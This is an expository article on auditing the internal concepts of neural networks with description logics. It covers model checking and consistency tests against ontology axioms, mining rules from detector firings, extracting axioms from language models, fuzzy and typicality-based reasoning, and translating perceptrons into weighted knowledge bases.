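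Křemen (2020), in *Description Logics*, gives the example of a headache that occurs in a leg. Three axioms together make this impossible: a headache is a pain located in a head, a pain has at most one location, and a leg is not a head. In a large ontology, such axioms may be very far apart. The medical ontology SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 axioms, according to *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026). That paper tests whether language models can pick out the axioms that justify a conclusion from among similar-sounding but irrelevant ones.

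Changing any one axiom in a justification can break it, and logic alone doesn't determine which one to change. If the auditor deleted axiom 5, sled dogs could exist again, but the ontology would no longer entail that they are dogs. *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (Troquard, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2017) proposes replacing an axiom with a less demanding one. For example, the auditor could weaken axiom 5 to SledDog ⊑ Dog, or axiom 6 to Transport ⊑ Vehicle ⊔ Animal. The second change is probably closer to the truth, since the error in the original set is the claim that only vehicles transport anything. In the paper's tests on existing life-science ontologies, weakening kept significantly more of the original knowledge than deletion did.

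An auditor should finish these repairs before looking at the network's results, because someone who weakens axioms after seeing which ones a network violates can make any network pass.

### Testing the axioms on a table of firings

In model checking, a program searches a table of firings for rows that break an axiom. The example of the six invented photographs of terriers and a kitten uses this procedure.

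Web developers face a similar task when they check a database against constraints, often written in a language called SHACL. Bogaerts, Jakubowski and Van den Bussche (2021) argue that SHACL is a description logic that differs from OWL mainly in how it treats the data. OWL treats data as a set of statements that many situations could satisfy, and its standard task is to deduce what else must be true. In SHACL, the data is a single interpretation, and the standard task is to check whether the constraints hold there. *Using Description Logics for RDF Constraint Checking and Closed-World Recognition* (2014) shows that ordinary database queries can do much of this checking. The model-checking part of an audit is therefore simple to run.

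A table of which concept detectors fire on which inputs can't be inconsistent on its own. It has exactly one entry, yes or no, for each detector on each input, and those entries determine the entries for combinations such as Dog ⊓ Vehicle. A network's extracted concepts can therefore be incoherent only relative to axioms that people supply. For example, if "dog", "cat" and "vehicle" all fire on one picture, this is a contradiction only if someone has stated that the classes exclude one another.

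Some rules, such as Dog ⊓ Wet ⊑ Dog, hold in every interpretation, so nobody needs to supply them and no table can violate them. If an auditor trains a separate probe for wet dogs, it could well fire where the "dog" detector doesn't. That disagreement counts as an error only because of the axiom WetDog ⊑ Dog, which someone wrote because of what the two names mean in English.

Axioms about parts and relations are harder to test on a table. Suppose the ontology contains Dog ⊑ ∃hasPart.Leg, and the auditor has detectors for objects and their parts. A close-up of a dog's face counts as a violation, because the dog's legs are outside the picture and so missing from the table. An auditor can avoid these false violations by using only pictures that show the whole animal, or by leaving such axioms out of the model-checking part of the audit.

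If every axiom holds without exception, so does everything the axioms entail, but if the auditor tolerates a few exceptions, an entailed statement can have more exceptions than the axioms do. *Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (Ozaki, 2020) defines the *confidence* of C ⊑ D as the share of C's members that are also in D, which is what Uyterlinde and colleagues measured as consistency. In Ozaki's example, about products bought together, two rules that form a chain each have a confidence of 75%, but the rule that follows from them has only 50%.

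The drop can be much larger when the middle class is big. Suppose "dog" fires on 100 inputs, and "mammal" fires on 95 of these and on 905 others. If "animal" fires on 95% of the 1,000 "mammal" inputs, Dog ⊑ Mammal and Mammal ⊑ Animal both have a confidence of 95%. But the 50 "mammal" inputs where "animal" doesn't fire could all be "dog" inputs, and "animal" could also fail to fire on the 5 "dog" inputs where "mammal" doesn't fire. "Animal" would then fire on 45 of the 100 "dog" inputs, giving Dog ⊑ Animal a confidence of 45%. An auditor who accepts exceptions should therefore test the important entailed axioms directly, as well as the stated ones.

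### How many violations should an auditor expect?

The number of violations means little until the auditor has compared it with the detectors' error rates. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose "dog" fires on 120 inputs and "mammal" fires on 111 of them. The other 9 inputs break Dog ⊑ Mammal, for a violation rate of 9/120, or 7.5%. Suppose also that the "mammal" probe missed 7% of dogs in an earlier test on hand-labelled pictures. If all 120 inputs really show dogs, probe error alone predicts

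0.07 × 120 = 8.4 misses.

The 9 violations are close to the 8.4 the auditor should have expected. If misses are independent, the standard deviation is √(120 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 2.8, and 9 or more misses would occur about 46% of the time. The auditor would need to see at least 14 violations, a rate of 11.7%, before the probability of getting that many by chance fell below 5%.

The 7% is itself an estimate. If it came from 14 misses on 200 labelled dogs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 11%, so the auditor should expect between 5 and 14 violations. False "dog" firings raise the expected number. If 5 of the 120 inputs showed no mammal and the "mammal" probe correctly did not fire on them, the auditor should expect 5 + 0.07 × 115, or about 13 violations.

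When the "dog" detector is accurate, the share of dogs that the "mammal" probe misses and the share of "dog" firings that break the axiom are almost the same measurement. If the two rates match, checking the axiom has added no new information, and the 7% could still come from the network or the probe. Comparing dogs with mammals in general helps. If the probe missed 2% of all mammals but 7.5% of dogs, the higher rate for dogs would need explaining, though finding the cause would take further experiments.

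### Treating firings as facts

In the consistency test, the auditor gives a reasoner the ontology and a list of facts, such as Dog(photo4) if the "dog" detector fires on photo 4. The reasoner uses the tableau rules to look for a situation in which all the facts and axioms are true. If it can't find one, the detectors' outputs contradict the ontology.

This test can work even when some detectors are missing. Suppose the auditor has detectors for "dog" and "vehicle" but none for "mammal" or "animal". Model checking can't evaluate any of the first four axioms as written, because each mentions a class with no column in the table. But a reasoner given Dog(photo4) and Vehicle(photo4) will infer that the thing in photo 4 is a mammal, hence an animal, and therefore not a vehicle, which contradicts Vehicle(photo4).

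The reasoner's ability to fill gaps also makes the consistency test miss most broken subsumptions. Under the open-world assumption, a class is unknown rather than false when its detector doesn't fire, so the reasoner adds the missing class without finding a contradiction. Three of the six photographs in the earlier table broke an axiom, but the test would find only the terrier in a van, where "animal" and "vehicle" fired together. It would pass the terrier in a coat, where "animal" did not fire, and the terrier in a bath, where "mammal" did not fire.

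To catch these, the auditor has to record a negative fact, such as ¬Mammal(photo3), whenever a detector does not fire. If the auditor does this for every detector and every input, the consistency test gives the same result as model checking for any axiom without roles, because the facts then determine every entry in the table and leave none for the reasoner to fill in.

As a compromise, the auditor could use two cut-offs per detector. Scores above the higher one would be recorded as the concept being present, scores below the lower one as its being absent, and scores in between would not be recorded. The reasoner would then report a broken subsumption only when the narrower concept's detector scores above its higher cut-off and the broader concept's detector scores below its lower one. This suits the open-world assumption, which treats anything unrecorded as unknown.

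Reasoners also allow for things that nobody has named. In the close-up of a dog's face, the axiom Dog ⊑ ∃hasPart.Leg doesn't cause a contradiction, because the reasoner assumes a leg that isn't listed in the facts. Krötzsch and colleagues describe overlooking this as a common mistake. If an ontology includes the statement that Julia has at least three children but only John is named, people expect a contradiction, but the other two may just be unnamed.

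A single contradiction makes the reasoner's other answers useless. An ontology entails whatever is true in all of its models, and an inconsistent ontology has no models, so it entails every statement. If the auditor loaded all six photographs together, the terrier in a van would make the set inconsistent, and the reasoner could derive both that the kitten is a dog and that it isn't. With thousands of inputs and imperfect detectors, at least one contradiction will nearly always occur, so the auditor should test one input at a time and count the failures.

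Justifications then show which readings to suspect. For the terrier in a van, there are three:

- "Animal" and "vehicle" fired, and axiom 4 forbids the pair.
- "Mammal" and "vehicle" fired, and axioms 2 and 4 forbid the pair.
- "Dog" and "vehicle" fired, and axioms 1, 2 and 4 forbid the pair.

The "vehicle" reading is in all three justifications, so withdrawing it alone would remove the contradiction. The auditor could keep it only by withdrawing "dog", "mammal" and "animal" together or by giving up an axiom. None of these repairs would be right here, because the photograph shows both a dog and a vehicle. Justifications narrow the search, but a person still has to check the photograph.

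Some tools combine the two ways of treating data. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) uses an ontology to fill in missing facts and then checks the completed data against separate constraints. An audit must not use the same axiom for both steps. If Dog ⊑ Animal fills in facts, the program will label every dog an animal, and a constraint requiring every dog to be an animal can never fail.

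### What the reasoning costs

A reasoner's running time depends mainly on which connectives the axioms use. In ALC, deciding whether one class subsumes another takes exponential time in the worst case. A tableau gives an idea of why, since each "or" can double the number of combinations to try, and 20 independent choices allow about a million.

A smaller description logic called EL has only "and", "some" and ⊤, with no "or", "not" or "all", and checking subsumption in it takes polynomial time. Krötzsch and colleagues explain that this remains true when ⊥ and several other features are added. With ⊥, EL can express disjointness, and so all six axioms about dogs and vehicles. The auditor can also record that photo3 is not a mammal by creating a class NonMammal, declaring it disjoint from Mammal, and asserting NonMammal(photo3). EL still cannot express that every animal is a vertebrate or an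 invertebrate, because that requires "or" on the right-hand side.

*Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju, 2023) reports that standard reasoners are still slow on ontologies that are both large and expressive, and that they can't handle noisy or inconsistent ones. Oudshoorn and colleagues prove that checking constraints combined with an ontology takes exponential time in the worst case, even when the ontology is very simple. If the ontology and constraints are fixed, however, the time grows only polynomially with the data.

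A network audit would probably involve tens or hundreds of classes, far fewer than a medical ontology, but it would repeat the consistency test on thousands of inputs. Lazzari and colleagues' system, built to keep a classifier's predictions consistent with an ontology, suits this repeated testing. It translates the ontology once into a *circuit*, a fixed network of sums and products. Given a list of facts encoded as zeros and ones, the circuit outputs 1 if they are consistent with the ontology and 0 if they aren't. It can process many lists at once on a graphics processor, and on large amounts of data it ran up to a thousand times faster than existing reasoners. The method doesn't require the zeros and ones to come from a classifier's outputs, so in principle they could come from detectors on its hidden layers.

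### Extracting rules from activations

The checks so far start with rules that people wrote. One can also look for rules that a network's concepts appear to follow. A table of firings is a finite interpretation, and Ozaki describes how to mine rules from one. A program searches for pairs of classes where C ⊑ D has high confidence and enough inputs belong to both classes. The second condition excludes rules that hold only because a detector never fires.

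The auditor can then merge the mined rules with the human ontology and use a reasoner to check whether any class has become unsatisfiable. This could reveal conflicts that involve several rules at once, including some that depend on classes that have no detector.

Merging mined rules with a human ontology could also produce false alarms, because a reasoner treats a rule with 95% confidence as if it had no exceptions. Suppose the program mines "every bird flies", which is true of 95% of the bird pictures, and the human ontology includes the rules that penguins are birds and don't fly. The merged ontology then entails that penguins can't exist, even if every detector is perfect. But if the auditor accepts only rules without exceptions, as the related method of formal concept analysis does, a single detector error can remove a true rule. When a mined rule causes a conflict, the auditor should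 therefore check its exceptions in the table.

Both mining methods treat a missing entry as a "no". Ozaki mentions that Baader and colleagues avoid this by letting the data record yes, no or unknown and having an expert decide whether a proposed rule should hold. In an audit, that expert would have to know what the detector responds to, not only what its name means.

### Extracting axioms by asking questions

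One can ask a language model about the rules directly. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that researchers have given less attention to extracting axioms automatically than to extracting terms and hierarchies. The most detailed experiment is in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (2025), by Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues. They gave a learning program the class and role names of an existing ontology and had it reconstruct the axioms by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as "Can Algae be considered a subcategory of Plant?"

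The program first queries the model about every pair of named classes and collects the subsumptions the model accepts. It then generates a random sample of candidate axioms, including ones with "and" and "some", and queries the model about each. If the model accepts a candidate that doesn't follow from the axioms collected so far, the program makes further queries to find a short, informative version of it, adds that version to the collection, and draws a new sample. It stops when a whole sample produces no disagreement.

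A formula from learning theory sets the size of the sample. With A possible axioms, n axioms in the target ontology, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ,

sample size = ln(Aⁿ/δ) / ε.

For the animal ontology, A is 6,936 and n is 12. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this gives 542 questions per sample. If the answers come from a consistent ontology, the program then has at least a 90% chance of misjudging no more than 20% of the candidate axioms. This guarantee is weak because the published scores imply that only about 6% of the candidates are true, so a program that learned nothing and rejected them all would satisfy it.

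Magnini and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted axioms that the original ontology entails) with recall (the share of the original's axioms that the program recovers). They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral, which are open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters.

| Setting | F1 |
|---|---|
| Five small ontologies, questions in plain English (average) | 0.51 |
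| Five small ontologies, questions in formal OWL syntax (average) | 0.26 |
| Animals, best result (Mixtral, plain English) | 0.78 |
| Nine medical modules (Mistral) | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| All ontologies, error-free simulated teacher | 0.89 to 1.00 |

The last row shows that the learning program works well when it is given correct answers, so most of the errors come from the language models. On an ontology of cell types, with formal syntax and a minimal prompt, three of the four models had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.163, the same scores they would get by accepting every possible axiom. The models did much better on subsumptions between two named classes than on axioms with "some". All four are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and current models would very likely score higher.

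Some of the counted errors are true statements that don't follow from the reference ontology. For example, Mistral accepted that carnivores eat some animal. Mistral also accepted a false statement, that every carnivore is a mammal.

This false axiom shows how a merge test could work, although Magnini and colleagues did not run one. EL cannot express a contradiction, so the extracted axioms can't conflict with one another. Suppose an auditor merges Carnivore ⊑ Mammal with a human ontology which states that crocodiles are carnivores and reptiles, and that no reptile is a mammal. Crocodile becomes unsatisfiable. The justification contains four axioms, only one of which came from the model, so the auditor knows which one to check first. If the human ontology had no axioms about reptiles, the false axiom would cause no conflict.

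The experiment's design also hid inconsistencies that an auditor would want to see. The language models sometimes accepted a set of axioms but rejected one that follows from them. Magnini and colleagues then counted the rejected axiom as true, and they kept only the first answer to any repeated question. Both decisions make sense for building a usable ontology, but in an audit the program should record every answer it overrides, because that is where the model's answers break the rules of logic.

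Axioms extracted this way describe a model's answers, and its activations may follow different rules. Ozaki writes in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* that one can't take a theory extracted from a black-box model as an explanation of the model's internal behaviour. The theory can still reveal patterns in what the model does. In an experiment Ozaki describes, researchers extracted if-then rules from BERT-family language models and used them to confirm earlier findings of gender bias about occupations.

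An auditor could answer the same questions, such as "Is every carnivore a mammal?", from a table of which concept detectors fire on which inputs. Suppose the model answers yes, but on crocodiles its "carnivore" detector fires and its "mammal" detector does not. The model's answer would then disagree with its internal concepts, so rules drawn from its answers could not replace rules drawn from its activations, or vice versa.

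## What if membership is a matter of degree?

Every check described so far starts from a table of yes/no labels. Detectors output scores, though, so an auditor first has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can change the result. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the "dog" detector gives a photograph 0.8 and the "mammal" detector gives it 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, both detectors fire and the photograph satisfies Dog ⊑ Mammal. At 0.7, only "dog" fires and the photograph violates the axiom. At 0.9, neither fires and the photograph satisfies the axiom again.

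When two detectors share a cut-off, an input breaks C ⊑ D if its score for C reaches the cut-off and its score for D does not. The axiom therefore holds at every cut-off only if the general concept, D, scores at least as high as the specific one, C, on every input. If D scores lower on some inputs, the choice of cut-off can greatly affect the result, as it did when Uyterlinde and colleagues tested CLIP.

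Fuzzy logic avoids a cut-off by giving statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. This suits categories that people treat as graded (most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is). Engineers have used fuzzy rules to monitor a pedestrian detector. But an auditor who uses degrees must choose how to calculate with them, and that choice can change the result as much as the choice of cut-off does.

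### Calculating with degrees

In a fuzzy description logic, an interpretation gives each thing in the domain a degree of membership in each class, as Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) explain in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. Connectives such as "and" and "not" then need formulas that calculate the degree of membership in a compound class from the degrees for its parts. The three best-known sets of formulas come from the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logics. In the table, a and b are the degrees to which an input belongs to C and D.

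| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C and D" | min(a, b) | max(a + b − 1, 0) | a × b |
| "if C then D" | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |
| Dog 0.8, Mammal 0.6: "if dog then mammal" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Dog 0.6, Cat 0.5: "dog and cat" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dog 0.6, Cat 0.5: "if dog and cat, then ⊥" | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

In each column, the "and" formula determines the "if" formula. The degree of "if C then D" is the largest number c for which "a and c" does not exceed b. In the product logic, for example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, then c is 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and any larger c would give a product above 0.6. Logicians call an implication defined this way *residuated*.

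An auditor who required a degree of at least 0.7 would pass the first photograph in two of the logics and fail it in the Gödel logic. The three logics differ much more on the exclusion rule. In the Gödel and product logics, any overlap above zero makes "no dog is a cat" completely false, while in the Łukasiewicz logic an overlap of 0.1 lowers its degree by only 0.1. Many detectors use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output is never exactly 0. With such detectors, every exclusion rule would have degree 0 in the Gödel and product logics.

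Nothing in the network determines which logic is right. The value of the Łukasiewicz implication is the share of cut-offs at which the input obeys the axiom. The first photograph breaks Dog ⊑ Mammal for cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.8, a fifth of the scale, so its degree is 0.8. For exclusion rules, however, the share of cut-offs at which "dog" and "cat" both fire is 0.5, which is the Gödel value. An auditor who wanted to average over cut-offs would therefore need the Łukasiewicz formula for implications and the Gödel formula for exclusions.

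Other definitions work less well. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (Giordano, 2021) also describes Zadeh's logic, where "if C then D" has degree max(1 − a, b). This gives 0.6 for the first photograph, which seems reasonable. But if an input belongs to Dog with degree 0.5, "if dog then dog" also has degree 0.5, even though no detector could break that rule.

Rephrasing an axiom can change its degree too. In ordinary logic, "every dog is a mammal" and "no dog is a non-mammal" mean the same thing. With product conjunction and 1 − a for "not", the first photograph is a dog and a non-mammal to degree 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.68, compared with 0.75 from the implication. Hinnerichs, Tang and colleagues (2022) use the second phrasing in *FALCON*, a program that learns approximate models of an ontology by reducing such overlaps. The user chooses the formulas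 for "and", "or" and "not". That is reasonable for a program that tries to satisfy an ontology, but an auditor who tuned the formulas after seeing the scores would be choosing the result of the audit.

Fuzzy logic is lenient about each input but strict about the whole set, because the degree of C ⊑ D is the lowest degree that "if C then D" takes on any input. Suppose 999 photographs obey Dog ⊑ Mammal perfectly and one scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "mammal". The axiom's degree is then 0.1 in the Gödel logic, 0.2 in the Łukasiewicz logic and 0.11 in the product logic. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also describe a measure that averages over inputs:

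(sum of the degrees of "C and D") / (sum of the degrees of C)

With yes-or-no scores, this is the consistency that Uyterlinde and colleagues measured. If the other 999 photographs had an average "dog" score of 0.5, the result with Gödel conjunction would be above 0.99. An auditor would want both the fuzzy degree, which shows how bad the worst case is, and the average, which shows how much such cases affect the overall result.

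### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

Fuzzy logic treats 0.8 as a degree of truth. This makes sense for a cross between a dog and a wolf, which might be a dog to degree 0.8 however closely anyone examines it. For a blurred photograph of a terrier, 0.8 could only be the probability that the animal is a dog, since it either is one or isn't. A raw activation need not be a degree of truth or a probability. Dalal and colleagues' crosswalk neuron averaged 0.38 of its maximum activation on held-out crosswalk pictures, but 0.38 is neither the degree to which those pictures show a crosswalk nor the probability that they do.

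Two scores can be acceptable as degrees of truth but impossible as probabilities. An unusual animal could be a dog to degree 0.6 and a cat to degree 0.5. But if no animal can be both, these scores can't be the probabilities that it is a dog and that it is a cat, because they add up to more than 1. Likewise, nobody can consistently give a photograph an 80% chance of showing a dog and a 60% chance of showing a mammal, since every dog is a mammal.

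Probabilities also have no general formula for "and". If "dog" has probability 0.6 and "cat" 0.5, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how the two are related. It is 0.3 if they are independent. The values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 are the Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product values from the table, so choosing a fuzzy conjunction amounts to assuming how the two concepts overlap, which is what the exclusion rule was supposed to test.

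A dog detector is *calibrated* if its scores match frequencies, so that 80% of the photographs it scores at 0.8 show dogs. Without calibration or some other shared scale, comparing the scores of two detectors means little. Suppose we cube each "dog" score. The photographs stay in the same order, so with an adjusted cut-off the detector separates dogs from other things as well as before. But 0.8 becomes 0.51, below the "mammal" score of 0.6, so the first photograph now fully obeys the axiom in all three logics.

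Calibrating each detector separately still doesn't guarantee that their scores are consistent with each other. If 60% of the photographs in a collection show mammals, a "mammal" detector that outputs 0.6 for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. On any clear picture of a dog, a good "dog" detector would score higher than 0.6, and the pair would break the axiom. The violation would then come from the "mammal" detector, and the network itself might still represent mammals well.

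Giordano and Theseider Dupré give a formal reason why one may read an activation as a probability. Following Zadeh, they define the probability of a fuzzy class C as its average degree of membership, weighted by how likely each input is. If μ(x) is the probability of input x, the probability of C given x is

C(x) × μ(x) / μ(x) = C(x),

which is the activation itself. They suggest treating it as a degree of belief that x belongs to C. The derivation works for any function with values between 0 and 1, including the cubed "dog" score, so it permits the probability reading without showing that the scores match any frequencies.

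### "Most" does not chain

An auditor could instead keep yes-or-no scores and accept rules that hold most of the time. But a conclusion drawn from two such rules can hold much less often than either rule, as in an earlier example, or never. Suppose 9 of 10 A's are B's, and 90 of 100 B's are C's. The 10 B's that are not C's can include all 9 A's that are B's. If the remaining A isn't a C either, no A is a C.

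The relative sizes of the classes determine how much survives. If a share p of the A's are B's and a share q of the B's are C's, then the share of A's that are C's is at least

p − (1 − q) × (number of B's) / (number of A's).

If A and B are the same size, two 90% rules guarantee 80%. If B is ten times as large as A, as above, the formula gives −10%, so the rules guarantee nothing. In a hierarchy of kinds, the middle class is usually much larger than the specific one, as mammals are compared with dogs. The guarantee is therefore weakest for these hierarchies, where an auditor would most want to use it.

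Fuzzy degrees chain in all three logics. If C ⊑ D has at least degree α and D ⊑ E at least degree β, then C ⊑ E has at least the degree that the logic assigns to "α and β". For two axioms with degree 0.9, this guarantees 0.9 in the Gödel logic, 0.81 in the product logic and 0.8 in the Łukasiewicz logic. Chaining works because a fuzzy axiom limits how far any single input can violate it. "Every dog is nearly a mammal" rules out complete failures, whereas "nearly all dogs are mammals" allows a few, and these may be the very inputs that matter for the next rule. Small losses can still accumulate, and in the Łukasiewicz logic a chain of ten axioms with degree 0.9 guarantees only degree 0.

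Some researchers score the degree to which one concept in a language model includes another. Whether one can build a hierarchy from these scores depends on what kind of degree they measure.

### What a program can still decide

Moving from yes-or-no logic to fuzzy logic can make reasoning undecidable. ALC is decidable, but fuzzy description logics in general are not, as Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023) note in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*. They cite proofs by Cerami and Straccia, who studied Łukasiewicz logic, and by Borgwardt and Peñaloza. The undecidability arises with general inclusion axioms, which allow any class expression on either side of ⊑.

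Undecidability affects the ontology check and the consistency test, which have to consider every possible interpretation. It doesn't affect model checking, because a program can calculate the degree of any axiom from a finite table of scores with simple arithmetic.

The usual remedy is to allow only finitely many degrees: 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022) round activations to the nearest of these degrees and use the Gödel and Łukasiewicz formulas, which always return one of them. The product formula can return other values. For example, when n = 5, 4/5 × 3/5 is 12/25, which is not a multiple of 1/5.

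The choice of grid can change the result. The table below shows the Gödel implication for the first photograph after rounding its scores, 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "mammal".

| n | Dog | Mammal | "If dog then mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

With n = 1, the method is the same as a cut-off of 0.5. With n = 3, the two scores happen to round to the same value, so the photograph fully obeys the axiom. An auditor who uses a coarse grid should therefore repeat the check with several values of n.

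### Typical birds fly

Some rules that people accept have real exceptions, such as the rule that birds fly, which made penguins impossible in an earlier example. Giordano and colleagues work with a logic that has an extra symbol for such rules. T(Bird) stands for the typical birds, and

T(Bird) ⊑ Fly

means that typical birds fly. Logicians call rules like this *defeasible*, because they tolerate exceptions. An ontology can contain this rule and also state strictly that every penguin is a bird and that no penguin flies. Penguins are then satisfiable, although none of them can be a typical bird.

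In the fuzzy version, the typical members of a class are those with the highest degree of membership, as long as that degree is above zero. Each class has its own ranking, so one input can be more typical than another as a horse but less typical as a zebra. A set of weighted rules can describe such a ranking. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back* (Giordano, 2021) gives an example with the following weights for birds and penguins:

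| Property | Weight for Bird | Weight for Penguin |
|---|---|---|
| flies | +20 | −70 |
| has wings | +50 | none |
| has feathers | +50 | none |
| is a bird | none | +100 |
| is black | none | +50 |

Reddy is red, flies, and has wings and feathers. Opus has wings and feathers, is black to degree 0.8, and doesn't fly. Giordano and Theseider Dupré score an animal for a class by multiplying each property's weight for that class by the degree to which the animal has the property, then adding the results. As a bird, Reddy gets 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 and Opus gets 100. If Reddy is a bird to degree 1 and Opus to degree 0.8, their scores as penguins are 100 − 70 = 30 for Reddy and 80 + 40 = 120 for Opus. Reddy is therefore a more typical bird than Opus but a less typical penguin.

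For these two animals, the strict rule Bird ⊑ Fly fails badly because of Opus. Its degree is 0 in the Gödel and product logics and 0.2 in the Łukasiewicz logic. The typical rule T(Bird) ⊑ Fly has degree 1, because Reddy is the only typical bird and he flies.

Typicality also removes part of the problem of scale. Cubing every "bird" score would leave the same birds at the top, so the set of typical birds wouldn't change. But the scores for "flies", the class on the right of the rule, still need a meaningful scale if the auditor wants to know whether typical birds fly to degree 0.8 or more.

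*From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) applies the idea to self-organising maps, which are networks that arrange their units in a grid and match each input to the unit whose weights it most resembles. An input is more typical of a category the closer it lies to the units that represent the category. It counts as a member if it lies no farther from those units than the category's farthest training example. The training data therefore set the cut-off, although a single odd training example could greatly widen the category.

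Tolerating exceptions limits what one can infer. Typical penguins are birds and typical birds fly, but typical penguins don't fly, so typicality rules don't chain. Giordano checked which other patterns of inference still hold, using a standard list from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. Most do, depending on the formulas for the connectives and on how one states the patterns for degrees. If a rule must hold to degree 1, even "typical dogs are dogs" can fail, because the best example in the data may be a dog only to degree 0.9. If any degree above 0 is enough, a different pattern fails. Alviano and colleagues later used a definition under which that example is also a typical dog to degree 0.9, so "typical dogs are dogs" has degree 1 under the Gödel implication.

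The greater danger is that auditors will excuse any violation by calling the example atypical. The axiom that penguins are animals has no exceptions, so a network violates it if it classifies an unusual penguin as a penguin but not as an animal. Auditors should decide which axioms are strict before they look at the scores.

### A perceptron written as a knowledge base

A *multilayer perceptron* is a network whose units form layers. If unit k receives the outputs y₁, y₂, … with weights wₖ₁, wₖ₂, …, its own output is

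yₖ = φ(wₖ₁y₁ + wₖ₂y₂ + …),

where φ is the *activation function*. One can write the unit's constant term as the weight of an extra input that is always 1.

This sum has the same form as the scores for Reddy and Opus, and Giordano and Theseider Dupré use this similarity to translate a trained network into logic. They give each unit k a class Cₖ, and the unit's activation is the degree to which an input belongs to Cₖ. Each connection from unit j to unit k becomes a rule, T(Cₖ) ⊑ Cⱼ, with the connection's weight. The result is a *weighted knowledge base*, a set of defeasible rules with positive or negative weights.

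Suppose a "dog" unit receives "fur" with weight 3, "wheels" with weight −4 and a constant of −1. These weights give two rules, "typical dogs have fur" (+3) and "typical dogs have wheels" (−4), and the negative weight marks the second as implausible. An input with fur 0.9 and wheels 0.1 scores 2.7 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.3, which a sigmoid turns into an activation of 0.79. If wheels is 0.8 instead, the score is −1.5 and the activation is 0.18. The first input is the more typical dog according to both the rules and the activations.

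Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove that this agreement holds for every unit and any set of inputs if the activation function is strictly increasing and its values are above 0 and at most 1. Because the function is strictly increasing, a higher score always means a higher activation, and the reverse. The values must be above 0 because their definition gives an input with zero membership a score of minus infinity, which no real sum could match. The sigmoid meets both conditions.

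They also prove a weaker result for functions that take values from 0 to 1 and never decrease, but may have flat stretches. For these functions, a higher activation still implies a higher score, but inputs with different scores may share an activation. Neither result covers ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, because its values can exceed 1.

The knowledge base records the network's weights but not its activation function φ, so the same knowledge base describes every network that has those weights and an activation function that meets the conditions. Giordano introduced a stricter definition that also fixes φ. Under this definition, a class's degree of membership must equal φ applied to the weighted sum, which is how the network computes the unit's output.

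The translation gives every unit a symbol, such as C₇ for a hidden unit, and rules that connect it to other symbols, whether or not anyone knows what the unit responds to. It doesn't show that C₇ means "mammal", or that the unit obeys any axiom about mammals. Giordano and Theseider Dupré acknowledge that the meaning of hidden units is usually unknown. They point to an exception in Hinton's network for family relationships, where some hidden units represent a person's age. One could ask of that network whether an old person's husband is typically old too.

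### What the experiments checked

The first tests, by Giordano and Theseider Dupré, used two very small networks trained on the MONK's problems, a classic benchmark in which a program learns to classify robots by six features, such as head shape and jacket color. Each network had 17 yes-or-no inputs and one output. One had three hidden units and the other had two. A solver checked every possible robot, so the results are proofs about the rounded networks.

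In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. For n = 1, 3, 5 and 9, the solver confirmed in under ten seconds each that the robots with the highest output all satisfy this rule. It also rejected two stricter rules, each of which left out one way of qualifying, so the network had learned more than either of them.

For the same network, Giordano and Theseider Dupré also verified a description of each of the three hidden units. For example, the robots that activate the first unit most strongly either have a red jacket or have neither a round head nor a round body. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to checking internal concepts. The descriptions apply in one direction only, since a robot that fits one may not activate the unit.

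The second network was trained on data with some wrong labels, and it missed some robots that belonged to the class. With n = 1, the solver therefore found that the rule "typical non-members are really non-members" fails, but with n = 5 the rule holds. On the finer grid, a robot counts as a typical non-member only if its output rounds to 0, and the robots the network missed evidently had somewhat higher outputs. The network still misclassifies them, so a typicality rule can hold even when the network makes the errors that the rule seems to exclude.

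Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2022) later used a much larger network and a more practical task in *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models*. They selected 5,975 photographs of faces showing surprise, fear, happiness or anger. A program measured the strength of facial muscle movements in each photograph, and a network with hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 ReLU units learned to name the emotion from these measurements. The researchers then tested rules from psychology on 1,194 photographs, with n = 5.

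Of these photographs, 255 counted as typical cases of happiness.

| Rule for typical happiness | Counterexamples among 255 |
|---|---|
| one of four listed muscle movements, to degree 3/5 or more | 0 |
| smiling, to degree 3/5 or more | 1 |
| smiling, to degree 4/5 or more | 35 |

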